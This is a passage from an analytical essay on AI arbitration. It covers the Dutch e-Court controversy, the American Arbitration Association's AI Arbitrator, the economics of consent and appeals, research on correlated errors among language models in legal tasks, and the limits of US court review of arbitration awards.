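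The company decided thousands of debt cases a year. The arbitrators almost always allowed the insurers' claims, according to *The robot judge of e-Court* (de Ruiter, 2018), a report of a debate at the University of Amsterdam. That alone proves little, because most people an insurer pursues for an unpaid premium probably do owe it. It would be more useful to know how many of them replied or chose the state court within the month, but the justice ministry's two letters to parliament about e-Court in 2018 contain neither figure.

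### The criticism of 2018

In January 2018 investigative journalists and the national organisation of social legal advisers, who help people with debts and benefits, published critical accounts of e-Court. The government's answers to two opposition MPs, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk* (2018), go through the accusations one by one. (The Tweede Kamer is the lower house of the Dutch parliament.)

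One complaint concerned the month itself. The journalists described a case in which the debtor already owed €133 for the bailiff's summons after two weeks, and proceedings began after three. The company replied that its software made it impossible to start before the month was up, but it did not address the charge. Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, thought bailiffs had no right to bill debtors for these summonses, since the law did not require a bailiff to deliver them.

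Whether people understood the choice was also in dispute. The father of one debtor, Dennis, told the journalists he had not understood from the letter that they could still refuse. According to e-Court, its standard summons, website and rules all explained the right to go to the state court. Dekker accepted that the rules mentioned it but doubted that an average consumer could foresee the consequences of the choice, and wondered whether a month's notice protected people enough even when they knew about it. That doubt seems right, since someone who is behind on several bills may pay little attention to another letter, even one offering a choice between two tribunals.

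The MPs also quoted an e-Court arbitrator as saying that he did not check whether the papers were right, never spoke to the parties, and signed the judgments without looking at them. If so, the headlines were fair to call e-Court a "robot judge", although it seems to have automated something closer to clerical processing than to the legal reasoning of today's AI systems. Dekker called decision-making without any human involvement a point of concern. EU data-protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal effects. One exception is explicit consent, but it is hard to see how letting a deadline pass could count as that.

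Dekker's letter of 16 April, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018), adds that the clause let insurers bring claims against customers but did not let customers bring claims against insurers that had refused to pay their medical bills. Bauw objected that the company had a commercial contract with the businesses that brought the cases, and that an arbitrator who rejected too many claims would have put that contract at risk.

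### What the judges did

The legal advisers made sixteen recommendations. They also asked judges to withhold approval from e-Court's awards until further notice because nobody was testing the awards against consumer law. The MP Buitenweg (2018) recorded this request in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Buitenweg*, which proposed that the government investigate what form of digital arbitration would meet the standards of the rule of law.

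This is the most serious charge because of what a silent debtor stood to lose. She would probably have been silent in the state court too, but a Dutch judge must check whether a consumer contract has unfair terms and whether the creditor's collection costs exceed the legal limits, even when the consumer doesn't appear. Arbitrators have the same duty, and Dekker did not know how far e-Court's arbitrators carried it out. Suppose an insurer adds €40 too much in collection costs to 5,000 bills. A judge who checks may find the error in the first file. If nobody checks and no debtor responds, the debtors overpay by €200,000 in total and nobody complains or appeals.

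The last safeguard was the judge who gave permission to enforce the award, but judges disagreed about how closely the law allowed them to examine it. Most requests for permission had gone to one court, in Overijssel. In April 2018 the judges who handle small claims decided to use e-Court's next request to refer the question to the Supreme Court. e-Court then withdrew all its pending requests.

e-Court brought one more case and made its own request for the same referral to the Supreme Court. According to the minister's second letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018) of 11 October, the dispute was between a health insurer and two of its customers, e-Court's founder and her mother. The founder was by then the director of the body that administered e-Court's cases. In June the Overijssel court refused to enforce the award, because nothing showed that the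 arbitrator was impartial and independent, and it declined to refer the question. The Supreme Court therefore did not get to rule on ordinary debtors.

In November 2018 Bauw wrote that e-Court was at a standstill and had posted nothing new on its website since April. Its last press release had responded to Dekker's critical letter, under a headline about the minister's appreciation of e-Court. Dekker still favoured cheap online dispute resolution and was studying a more accessible debt procedure within the state courts.

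### The AI Arbitrator's first year

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) treats silence in the opposite way. If the respondent misses the deadline to answer, the AI Arbitrator closes the case. Until July 2026, a software fault let respondents continue their answer after the case had closed. The AAA fixed this in release 1.6.

The same release also fixed a filing form that defaulted to a binding award, a fault that matters more for consent. Users now have to choose between a binding and a non-binding award. Since the respondent still had to agree to the process, the harm was probably small. But the case file would have recorded a preference for a binding award that the claimant might never have had. Requiring a choice, with nothing preselected, is the best design for a term like this, and it takes the user about two seconds.

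It is less clear how many people have opted in. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Bridget McCormack, the AAA's chief executive, said requests to use the AI Arbitrator had flooded in. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later repeated her remark in its analysis of California's bill. But Quinn Emanuel reports that the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award by March, in part because both sides must agree to use it.

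Both statements can be true, since one party can make a request but a case requires both parties to agree. The timing suggests that few pairs of parties had agreed. The AAA told Bloomberg Government that a case takes 30 to 45 days with the AI Arbitrator, compared with 60 to 75 without it. By the end of March the service had been open for nearly five months, long enough to finish three cases one after another.

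How much the service was being used at the end of 2026 is only partly known. The July release notes mention mismatched party names on final awards and duplicate emails after an award is issued, so the platform was producing awards by then, although these could have been tests. In early December the American Arbitration Association named 17 arbitrators who work on the service, but did not say how many cases or awards there had been. For scale, 580 cases would be 0.1% of the AAA's 2025 caseload.

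Availability is also limited in California, where by July the AAA was offering only non-binding AI-led awards. The governor had not yet signed the ban on delegating decisions to AI. The AAA's restriction makes it less likely that the first court test of that law will involve the AAA.

### Do people object to an AI judge?

Distrust of AI is one possible explanation for the slow start. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that ordinary people rated proceedings before an AI as less fair than proceedings before a human judge. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret, and in some conditions it may have disappeared. Participants' preference for humans had more to do with accuracy and thorough consideration than with the party's chance to speak.

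The AI Arbitrator holds no hearing and the parties never see its analysis, so this evidence suggests the AAA has left out two things that make people more comfortable. It does let parties correct the summary of their case, which might reassure them somewhat. If people doubt its accuracy, publishing an error rate would also help the AAA more than another video about trust.

Yalcin and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, addressed take-up more directly by asking people whether they would go to court. Across two experiments, the 1,822 participants accepted that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low for emotionally complex cases. A dispute over one sentence in a building contract is far less emotional, so the AAA made a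 sensible choice in starting there.

These answers came from people considering imagined cases with no money at stake, and they predate the current generation of AI systems. They also concern what people want from a judge, whereas a respondent deciding whether to accept the AI Arbitrator wants to pay as little as possible.

### Why the other side refuses

Suppose the contract in the subcontractor's $18,000 dispute has no arbitration clause. If the contractor turns down the AI process, the subcontractor must either sue, which would cost each side $5,000, or give up. Assume that it is equally likely to do either, and that it would have a 90% chance of winning before the AI or a court.

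If the contractor refuses, it expects to pay $8,100 on the claim (half of 90% of $18,000) and $2,500 in legal costs, or $10,600 in total. If it agrees, it expects to pay $16,200. So it refuses, even though the AI process would cost the two firms $2,500 between them and refusal costs them $5,000 on average. The contractor need not have any opinion about AI. It would refuse any cheap and quick process, because it gains from the chance that the subcontractor gives up.

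Delay matters less if the contract already sends disputes to the AAA, because refusal then leads to ordinary arbitration. By the AAA's figures, ordinary arbitration takes about a month longer than the AI process, and a month's use of $18,000 is worth $120 at 8% annual interest. These contracts are the most likely source of cases for the AI Arbitrator, unless the contractor expects the two processes to give different results.

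A respondent that has already tried its payment clause on the Resolution Simulator may well expect the AI to make a mistake in its favour. The respondents who agree to AI adjudication after a dispute arises will therefore include some who know about a mistake that the claimant doesn't, which weakens the case for treating agreement after the dispute as the gold standard.

### If only post-dispute consent counts

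If courts and legislators accepted only agreements made after a dispute arises, because those best meet the conditions of consent, AI adjudication would stay small and mostly serve parties who both want a quick answer. A subscriber with a $30 overcharge would gain nothing, because the company would do better to refuse adjudication and wait for her to forget about it. The service's operators would also learn slowly, because a few dozen awards a year would be too few to work out an error rate for one type of clause.

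A fairer arrangement would bind the two sides at different times. The company would promise in its terms to accept AI adjudication whenever the customer asks for it, and the customer would decide after the dispute has arisen. The company could not refuse in order to wear the customer out, and the customer would give up nothing in advance. The EU's rules on consumer disputes allow this, because they protect only the consumer from being bound early. A contractor could make the same promise to its subcontractors, although the AAA's rules, read literally, might still let the contractor decline once a dispute arose.

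The promise does not help with the debts that e-Court handled, where the company makes the claim and the customer gains from delay or simply doesn't answer. Almost none of these customers will opt in. The realistic alternative is a state court, which doesn't need their consent and must check the claim. But a debtor who loses also pays the creditor's costs, so a fee of €476 instead of €85 could add up to €391 to her debt, less whatever the creditor would have spent on enforcing the award. A debtor whose insurer billed her correctly could therefore pay more for a court check she didn't request. This is a reason for the state to charge less for uncontested claims, which it has the power to do, but only a weak reason to treat her silence as a choice of e-Court.

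## Which errors an appeal can detect

An appeal starts when a losing party asks for one, so it can correct only the mistakes that the party suspects and thinks worth pursuing. Most of the debtors who never answered e-Court's letters would not have appealed either. The AAA's AI process has no appeal on the merits. If a provider added one, the number of wrong awards it corrected would depend heavily on what kinds of mistakes the system makes.

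### Random, systematic and correlated errors

The payment-clause error is systematic because it recurs wherever the clause appears. An AI system makes a random error if it overlooks one exhibit in a long file but would have noticed it on a second run.

Errors are correlated when two deciders tend to go wrong in the same cases. Suppose an AI arbitrator and an appeal reviewer each decide one case in ten wrongly. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will correctly decide nine out of ten of the cases the arbitrator got wrong. If they go wrong in exactly the same cases, the reviewer will correct none of them. The reviewer is 90% accurate either way, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence of how useful it is on appeal.

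AI systems need not share the same systematic errors. One system might misread a payment clause in a subcontract every time while a rival reads it correctly. An appeal to the rival would then work very well for any subcontractor who thought to bring one.

### Shavell's theory of appeals

The economist Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why a legal system should pay for a second tribunal when it could spend the money on a better first one. He argues that losing parties have information about mistakes. If they appeal when a decision is wrong, the higher tribunal hears only the cases they bring, which keeps the cost down. Shavell uses the same idea to explain why disappointed litigants have the right to start an appeal, since a higher tribunal that chose its own cases would have to look for errors without their help.

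Appeals can correct errors cheaply only if wronged parties appeal and other losers do not. The price of an appeal can separate the two groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that a subcontractor loses an $18,000 claim, that an appeal costs $3,000, and that a reviewer reverses 70% of wrong awards and 10% of right ones. A subcontractor that knows the award is wrong expects an appeal to bring in $12,600, so it appeals. One that knows its claim was bad expects $1,800, so it does not. The reviewer then hears only well-founded appeals, and nobody has to check the other files.

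If only wronged parties appeal, a judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reviewing the case, and then every loser would appeal. Shavell assumed that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Edward Schwartz criticised that assumption in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, and Shavell (1996) defended the model in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. In AI adjudication, if the same reviewer received thirty appeals about the same clause, that reviewer could reasonably infer something from them.

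Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal keeps adjudicators from straying too far from socially desirable decisions, and that this threat costs little when they decide well enough to avoid an appeal. It works less well on a language model, which has no reputation to protect. The model's provider does have a reputation, and might improve the system if reversals embarrassed it, but it would learn only of mistakes that a losing party had noticed and a reviewer had recognised.

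### What the losing party can see

The subcontractor's award is well written, quotes the payment clause accurately and cites real cases, but it wrongly concludes that the contractor owed the money only if the owner paid. A construction lawyer would probably spot the mistake quickly, but few small firms hire one to check an award that looks right.

Suppose the subcontractor thinks there is a 5% chance that the award is wrong. At the same reversal rates, 70% for wrong awards and 10% for correct ones, its chance of winning an appeal is 13% (5% of 70% plus 95% of 10%). That makes the appeal worth $2,340, less than its $3,000 cost, so the subcontractor doesn't appeal. Cutting the price to $2,000 would lead it to appeal. But subcontractors who deserved to lose have read equally convincing awards and have the same faint suspicion, so they would appeal too, and the price would no longer separate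 the two groups.

Human arbitrators also write persuasive awards that are wrong, but they tend to disagree with each other, and their disagreements can reveal errors. If one subcontractor wins under a clause and another loses under the same wording, and the two of them talk, the loser has a reason to complain. If an AI system dismisses every such claim, subcontractors have no conflicting outcomes to compare. They may conclude that the dismissals reflect what the clause means and stop bringing claims under it. The system's consistency, usually a virtue in a judge, removes one of the few signs of error that an ordinary party could notice.

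### How many errors an appeal corrects

The number of corrections is a product of four quantities:

errors corrected = cases × error rate × share of wronged parties who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong, 400 through random errors and 600 through the payment-clause error. Suppose also that 20% of the parties hurt by a random error appeal, since a missing exhibit or a wrong date is fairly easy to notice, but only 5% of the subcontractors hurt by the clause error do. The reviewer corrects 70% of the random errors that reach it. How many of the clause errors it corrects depends on whether it is prone to the same error as the system.

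| Error and reviewer | Wrong awards | Appealed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 400 | 80 | 56 |
| Payment clause, reviewer with the same blind spot (corrects 10%) | 600 | 30 | 3 |
| Payment clause, independent reviewer (corrects 70%) | 600 | 30 | 21 |

The appeal corrects 77 of the 1,000 wrong awards with an independent reviewer and 59 with the other reviewer. The independent reviewer corrects seven times as many clause errors, 21 instead of 3, but 579 subcontractors remain unpaid, mostly because 570 of them never appealed. Even a perfect reviewer could correct only the 30 clause errors that were appealed. For an independent reviewer to correct half of the clause errors, 71% of the wronged subcontractors would have to appeal, which is very unlikely.

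The appeal figures could also mislead the provider. The payment clause causes 60% of the errors but only 27% of the appeals that wronged parties bring (30 of 110). If the reviewer shares the blind spot, the clause accounts for only about 5% of the corrections, because the reviewer upholds 27 of those 30 awards. A manager who used reversals to find weak points might then conclude that the system handles the payment clause well.

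The formula leaves out the mistakes that appeals create. If losers in 2% of the 9,000 correct cases also appeal, and the reviewer wrongly reverses a tenth of those awards, there are 180 more appeals and 18 new errors. The net gain then falls from 77 to 59 with the independent reviewer and from 59 to 41 with the other. If the system happened to decide a payment clause case correctly and the contractor appealed, a reviewer that misreads the clause would probably reverse the award.

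### Why more reviewers may not help

A provider might answer all this by putting several reviewers on each appeal. Whether that helps depends on how closely their errors are correlated.

Suppose n reviewers each estimate what the contractor owes, and the panel awards the average. Each reviewer's error has variance s², the average squared distance from that reviewer's average error. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.

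To get the variance of the panel's error, start with the sum of the individual errors. Its variance contains n terms of s², one for each reviewer, and n(n − 1) terms of r·s², one for each reviewer paired with each of the others:

variance of the sum = n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²

The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is this quantity divided by n²:

variance of the average = s²/n + (n − 1)·r·s²/n = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

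As the panel grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero while r stays the same. If r is zero or more, the variance never falls below r·s², however many reviewers the provider hires.

If a single reviewer's estimates typically miss by about $3,000, averaging the estimates of three independent reviewers reduces the typical miss to about $1,730. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers reduce it only to about $2,450 and a hundred reduce it to $2,130. At that correlation, no panel can get below about $2,120. These figures cover only the scatter in the errors. If every reviewer leans $2,000 towards the contractor, so does the average.

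Voting has a similar weakness, because it reduces the number of corrections when each reviewer is unlikely to spot the error. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting the payment-clause error. A majority will spot it 78% of the time, so the panel can expect to correct 23 or 24 of the 30 appeals, compared with 21 for a single reviewer. If each has only a 10% chance, a majority will spot it less than 3% of the time, and the panel can expect to correct fewer than one appeal, compared with three for a single reviewer.

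### How accurate AI judges are

The AAA publishes no error rates for its system, so the figures above are guesses. Researchers have, however, compared AI systems with human judges on the same papers. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a dispute that the law professors Klerman and Spamann had already put to 61 US federal judges. (This is Eric Posner, a law professor, and not the Judge Posner of the three monkeys.)

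In the dispute, Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court puts her pain, suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so her award depends on which state's law applies. Some versions of the case are set in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. The others are set in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which of the two friends seemed more sympathetic.

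OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges were correct in 10 of 13 decisions under Wyoming's rule and 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard, but these groups are too small to prove a difference. Sympathy for either party had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The 52% figure probably makes the judges look worse than they are, since they had 50 minutes and no law clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, because the materials allow a court to weigh other connections to a state. The judges chose uncapped damages in 69% of cases when the law called for it in 54%, and some may have thought it unjust to take $500,000 from a badly injured woman. That might be a reason to prefer human judges, but a litigant could not know in advance which judges would share that view.

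GPT-5's perfect score also comes from only one dispute, run 25 times in each of eight versions. These 200 runs are good evidence that GPT-5 can handle this question consistently, and it is an ordinary legal question of the sort that real judges sometimes get wrong. They can't show whether GPT-5 would misread a clause that the experiment didn't contain.

Older models in the same experiment made systematic errors, which appeals handle badly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the law in 50% of its runs, about as often as the judges. But it applied South Dakota's standard correctly in every run and Wyoming's rule correctly in none, perhaps because it favoured the state where both friends lived regardless of the law. If a second run of GPT-4.1 had heard the appeals from Wyoming, it would have upheld every mistake.

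GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, followed the law 90% of the time. All 21 of its wrong decisions came in South Dakota cases in which the friends lived in Kansas. If it had as many runs as GPT-5, it decided 42% of those cases wrongly. Each error left the driver liable for $750,000 when the law as the experiment defined it called for $250,000, so every error went against the driver, just as the errors in the running example go against subcontractors.

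The newest models in the comparison scored highest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 92%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each.

In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o act as an appeal judge and decide 100 times whether to uphold a war crimes conviction, using materials that 31 US federal judges had already worked through. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how likeable the defendant was, while the judges did roughly the reverse. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) summarises the original study of the judges, in which changing the defendant's legally irrelevant identity moved their rate of upholding the conviction by 45 percentage points.

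GPT-4o may have leaned towards upholding convictions. When precedent pointed to reversal, it upheld them 16 percentage points more often than law students did. The gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, it would be a flaw in an appeal reviewer, because a reviewer that tends to uphold decisions corrects fewer errors of every kind.

Choosing between two states, or between upholding and reversing, is easier than writing a whole judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and the smaller Bielik model did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90, and their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. The judges who marked the written work found "cardinal errors". These are 2025 models, and one of them is the GPT-4.1 that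 failed every Wyoming case, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. It does suggest that a model can state the law correctly and still misapply it, which is roughly what happens with the payment clause.

### Answers that change from one run to the next

An AI system can also give different answers to the same question. In the best-known study, the law professor Jonathan Choi built on an experiment with five legal scenarios and 20 rewordings of each. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), he tested models including ChatGPT on 2,000 machine-generated rewordings of each scenario and found that their answers were unreliable as the wording changed. The results also depended on the choice of model and how the researcher turned its output into an answer.

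If an AI adjudicator is sensitive to wording, two subcontractors with the same contract and the same facts could describe their disputes differently, and one could win where the other loses. These errors look random from outside, since neither party chose its words with the system in mind. Posner and Saran tested for this problem by changing GPT-5's instructions, including telling it that it was part of an experiment, and it still followed the law every time. Their test was much lighter than the 2,000 rewordings in Choi's study, but it used a much newer model than the ones behind the results Choi's study is known for.

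A language model can give different answers to identically worded questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 legal disputes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, asking each model every question 20 times with its randomness setting at zero. Some models still gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions.

All three models changed their answers between runs on only 24 of the 500 questions. Much of the instability therefore seems to depend on the particular model, which helps appeals because a different model may well give a consistent answer where the first did not. A provider could also find many random errors before anyone complains by running each case several times and sending those with mixed results to a person. Rerunning would not catch GPT-4.1's mistake in Wyoming, which was the same every time.

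Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes experiments by doctoral student Carissa Chen, who tested whether popular language models could pass as an "ordinary reader" of legal text. She argued that the models are less stable and consistent than many people assume. If a provider also updates its model between the award and the appeal, the reviewer might disagree with the award for reasons largely unrelated to the argument on appeal.

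Human decisions vary as well, so a model's variation should be compared with theirs. In the Parker case, 23 judges considered South Dakota versions in which the friends lived in Kansas; 6 chose Kansas law and 17 chose Nebraska law. Parker's $500,000 depended on which judge she drew. Variation within one judge is much harder to measure than variation within a model, because a judge given the same file 20 times would remember it. An AI system that decides similar cases the same way would be an improvement for litigants, as long as someone other than the losing party checks whether its decisions are correct.

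### Errors that different models share

The obvious way to get an independent reviewer is to use a model from another company. Testing whether this works requires cases with known answers, and law has few of them. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers and that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning."

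Arbel and Hoffman tested readings of contracts against a known answer. They hid one clause in a real contract, described a situation in which it would apply, and asked readers to choose among four versions of what the parties had agreed. The hidden clause gave the right answer. Across three contracts, ordinary readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and language models 88%. Predicting a missing clause differs from deciding a dispute, but it tests much the same skill as reading a payment term in its context.

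They then gave 119 recent commercial contracts to six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. Each model got between 84% and 92% right. All six were right on 87 contracts, and all six were wrong on the same five. If the models made errors independently at these rates, the chance that all six would be wrong on even one contract would be about one in two thousand.

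In each of the five contracts, the hidden clause reversed the usual commercial or legal arrangement. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the licensor's consent. Across the whole set, the models were right 94% of the time when the clause was conventional and 60% when it was unusual, though this split is only suggestive because a model sorted the clauses into the two groups. An AI arbitrator with this tendency would probably treat an unusual contract as a normal one. In the running example, that would hurt a contractor whose contract made the owner's payment a condition of the debt, and a reviewer from another company might well agree with the mistake.

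Arbel and Hoffman report an average correlation of 0.54 between the errors of any two models, ranging from 0.36 to 0.75, with each wrong answer scored as 1 and each right answer as 0. With r = 0.54 in the panel formula, six such models reduce the variance about as much as 1.6 independent ones would, so a provider that advertised a panel of six leading models would be offering the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions. An unlimited number of such models would do no better than 1.9 independent ones.

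The models' disagreements were more useful than their votes. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87. A provider could catch most of the mistakes by sending the other 30 contracts to a person. It would still miss the two on which all six models, each from a different company, gave the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared errors on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. (This Kim is a computer scientist and isn't involved in the debate over boilerplate.) When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On the second, where most questions had more options, the figures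 were 42% and 13%. These percentages measure something different from r, so they can't be used as r in the panel formula.

Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A provider would naturally want the most accurate model available as its reviewer, but by this evidence that model is also the most likely to repeat the original system's mistakes.

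Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, which is close to what an AI appeal reviewer does. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise right answers to questions it got wrong. An appeal to an older or cheaper model could therefore reverse correct awards.

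Models' errors also overlap outside legal and exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Likely causes include training on much of the same internet text and refining the models with human feedback in similar ways. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which makes the figures less reliable, but at r = 0.74 a large panel could remove only about a quarter of the error variance.

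A human reviewer may also make the same error as the AI. In the South Dakota cases where the friends lived in Kansas, the driver moved to another state after the accident, but only where people lived at the time of the accident matters legally. In 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, GPT-4o treated the friends as living in different states, and 9 of the 17 judges who chose the wrong law did the same. If one of those nine judges had heard an appeal of GPT-4o's decision, the driver would probably have lost again for the same reason.

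## Court review of arbitration awards

If the subcontractor loses its $18,000 claim because the AI system misread the payment clause, it can still challenge the award in court. But a US judge will review how the arbitrator reached the result and mostly won't consider whether the result was right.

### What the Federal Arbitration Act allows

Under section 9 of the FAA (U.S. Code, *Title 9—Arbitration*, 2024), the winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award. The court "must grant" the request unless it cancels or corrects the award under section 10 or 11. The loser has three months to serve notice of a challenge.

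Section 10 lets a court cancel an award on four grounds:

- someone procured the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
- the arbitrators misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights, for example by refusing to hear material evidence;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

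Section 11 lets a court correct an award without cancelling it or reconsidering who should have won. It covers an "evident material miscalculation of figures", an equally evident mistake in describing a person or thing, a ruling on a matter nobody submitted, and defects of form.

Neither list includes misreading the contract. Losing parties have argued that arbitrators who misread a contract exceed their powers, because they may only apply it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013). John Sutter, a pediatrician, accused a health insurer of underpaying him and wanted to arbitrate on behalf of other New Jersey doctors too. Both sides asked the arbitrator to decide whether their contract allowed this. The arbitration clause did not mention class proceedings, but the arbitrator reasoned that it sent to arbitration everything it barred from court,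 including class actions.

All nine justices let the arbitrator's reading stand, although Justices Alito and Thomas would have had little trouble rejecting it if the decision had been theirs. Justice Kagan wrote that a court may ask only whether the arbitrator interpreted the contract at all, and that his interpretation holds "however good, bad, or ugly". She called the possibility of an arbitrator's mistakes "the price of agreeing to arbitration".

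The Court justified this deference on the ground that the parties "bargained for the arbitrator's construction" of their agreement. *Oxford Health* lets a judge check only whether the arbitrator interpreted the contract. If the arbitrator signed an AI-drafted award unread, the subcontractor could argue that no arbitrator had done so. The contractor would answer that both sides had bargained for an AI system's preliminary reading. An award that quotes the clause and explains it will look like interpretation whether or not the arbitrator read the draft, so most judges would probably not inquire further.

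Courts occasionally find that an arbitrator rewrote a contract instead of reading it. Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer, offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that his data did not come from the 2020 US election. An arbitration panel decided that a software expert, Robert Zeidman, had won. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the award because the panel had used outside evidence to change terms the judges thought were clear. The law firm Fredrikson now suggests that drafters who want a flexible reading expressly authorize arbitrators to consider such evidence. The subcontractor could also argue that the arbitrator rewrote the contract, since "within 30 days after receipt of payment" contains no "only if". But courts disagree about clauses like this one, so it's hard to call one of the competing readings a rewrite.

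### Manifest disregard

Some courts recognise a further ground, "manifest disregard of the law". The phrase comes from a passing remark in *Wilko v. Swan*, a 1953 Supreme Court decision, and the Court has since said that it may have referred only to the grounds in section 10.

The federal appeals courts disagree about whether a court may overturn an award for "manifest disregard of the law", and about what a challenger must prove (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, a challenger must show that the arbitrators knew the legal principle, understood that it controlled the outcome, and willfully refused to apply it. The Ninth Circuit requires proof that the arbitrator stated the law correctly and then ignored it. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, no longer accepts this ground. In January 2026 the Supreme Court again declined to settle the matter.

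One Fifth Circuit case resembles the running example with the parties reversed. According to the law firm Bradley's *Manifest Disregard Discarded* (2025), arbitrators awarded a drilling subcontractor over $1.6 million for standby costs on a gas pipeline, and the prime contractor objected that the subcontract did not allow the award. The judges upheld the award because the arbitrators had considered the evidence and recited the relevant terms.

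Even where manifest disregard survives as a ground for vacating an award, it requires that the arbitrator knew of the error. In the Ninth Circuit's *VIP Mortgage v. Gates* (2025), an arbitrator awarded legal fees although the parties had agreed that each side would bear its own. California Attorney's Fees' *Arbitration Where Parties Failed to Remind Arbitrator About Stipulation* reports that nobody had reminded the arbitrator, who had forgotten the agreement, and the award stood. The New York Law Journal (2026) interprets the decision as accepting that some factual errors can amount to manifest disregard, but forgetting a fact was evidently not enough.

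An AI system that loses track of one exhibit in a long file makes much the same mistake. With the payment clause, the system mistook the wrong rule for the right one, so it did not knowingly ignore the law, and neither did an arbitrator who missed the error. An arbitrator who notices the error in the draft and signs anyway has committed manifest disregard, but one who never reads the draft has not.

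### Agreeing to wider review

In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FAA doesn't let parties agree to have a judge correct mistakes of law in an arbitration award. Two firms that want a quick AI award therefore can't add this kind of review under the Act. Mattel had rented a factory site from Hall Street, and tests found the well water contaminated with an industrial solvent. The two agreed to arbitrate who should pay for the cleanup, on condition that a federal court would overturn any award containing an error of law. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel because he did not count a state drinking-water statute as an environmental law under the lease. The trial judge disagreed and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for Hall Street.

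The justices held, by six votes to three, that sections 10 and 11 contain the only grounds for review under the Act. Justice Souter relied on the words "must grant" and on the nature of the listed grounds, such as fraud and bias, which differ greatly from an honest mistake of law. He added that full appeals would turn arbitration into a prelude to litigation. Some lawyers had told the Court that businesses would abandon arbitration without wider review, and others that businesses would abandon the courts if wider review were allowed. Souter said the Court did not know who was right.

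Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought the decision defeated the purpose of the Act. Congress passed it in 1925 to make courts enforce arbitration agreements, but the Court refused to enforce part of an agreement that two companies had fairly negotiated. His view seems closer to what parties want, though the majority's reading fits the text better.

The majority left open whether state law might allow broader review, and some states do allow it. Within months, in *Cable Connection v. DIRECTV* (2008), the California Supreme Court upheld a contract that gave arbitrators no power to commit errors of law, which made an ordinary legal mistake an act beyond their powers. The Texas Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2011. Georgia's statute goes further and lists manifest disregard of the law as a ground for cancelling an award, according to a footnote in the law firm White & Case's *Visionary,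 Books + Cafe, LLC v. Bank OZK*.

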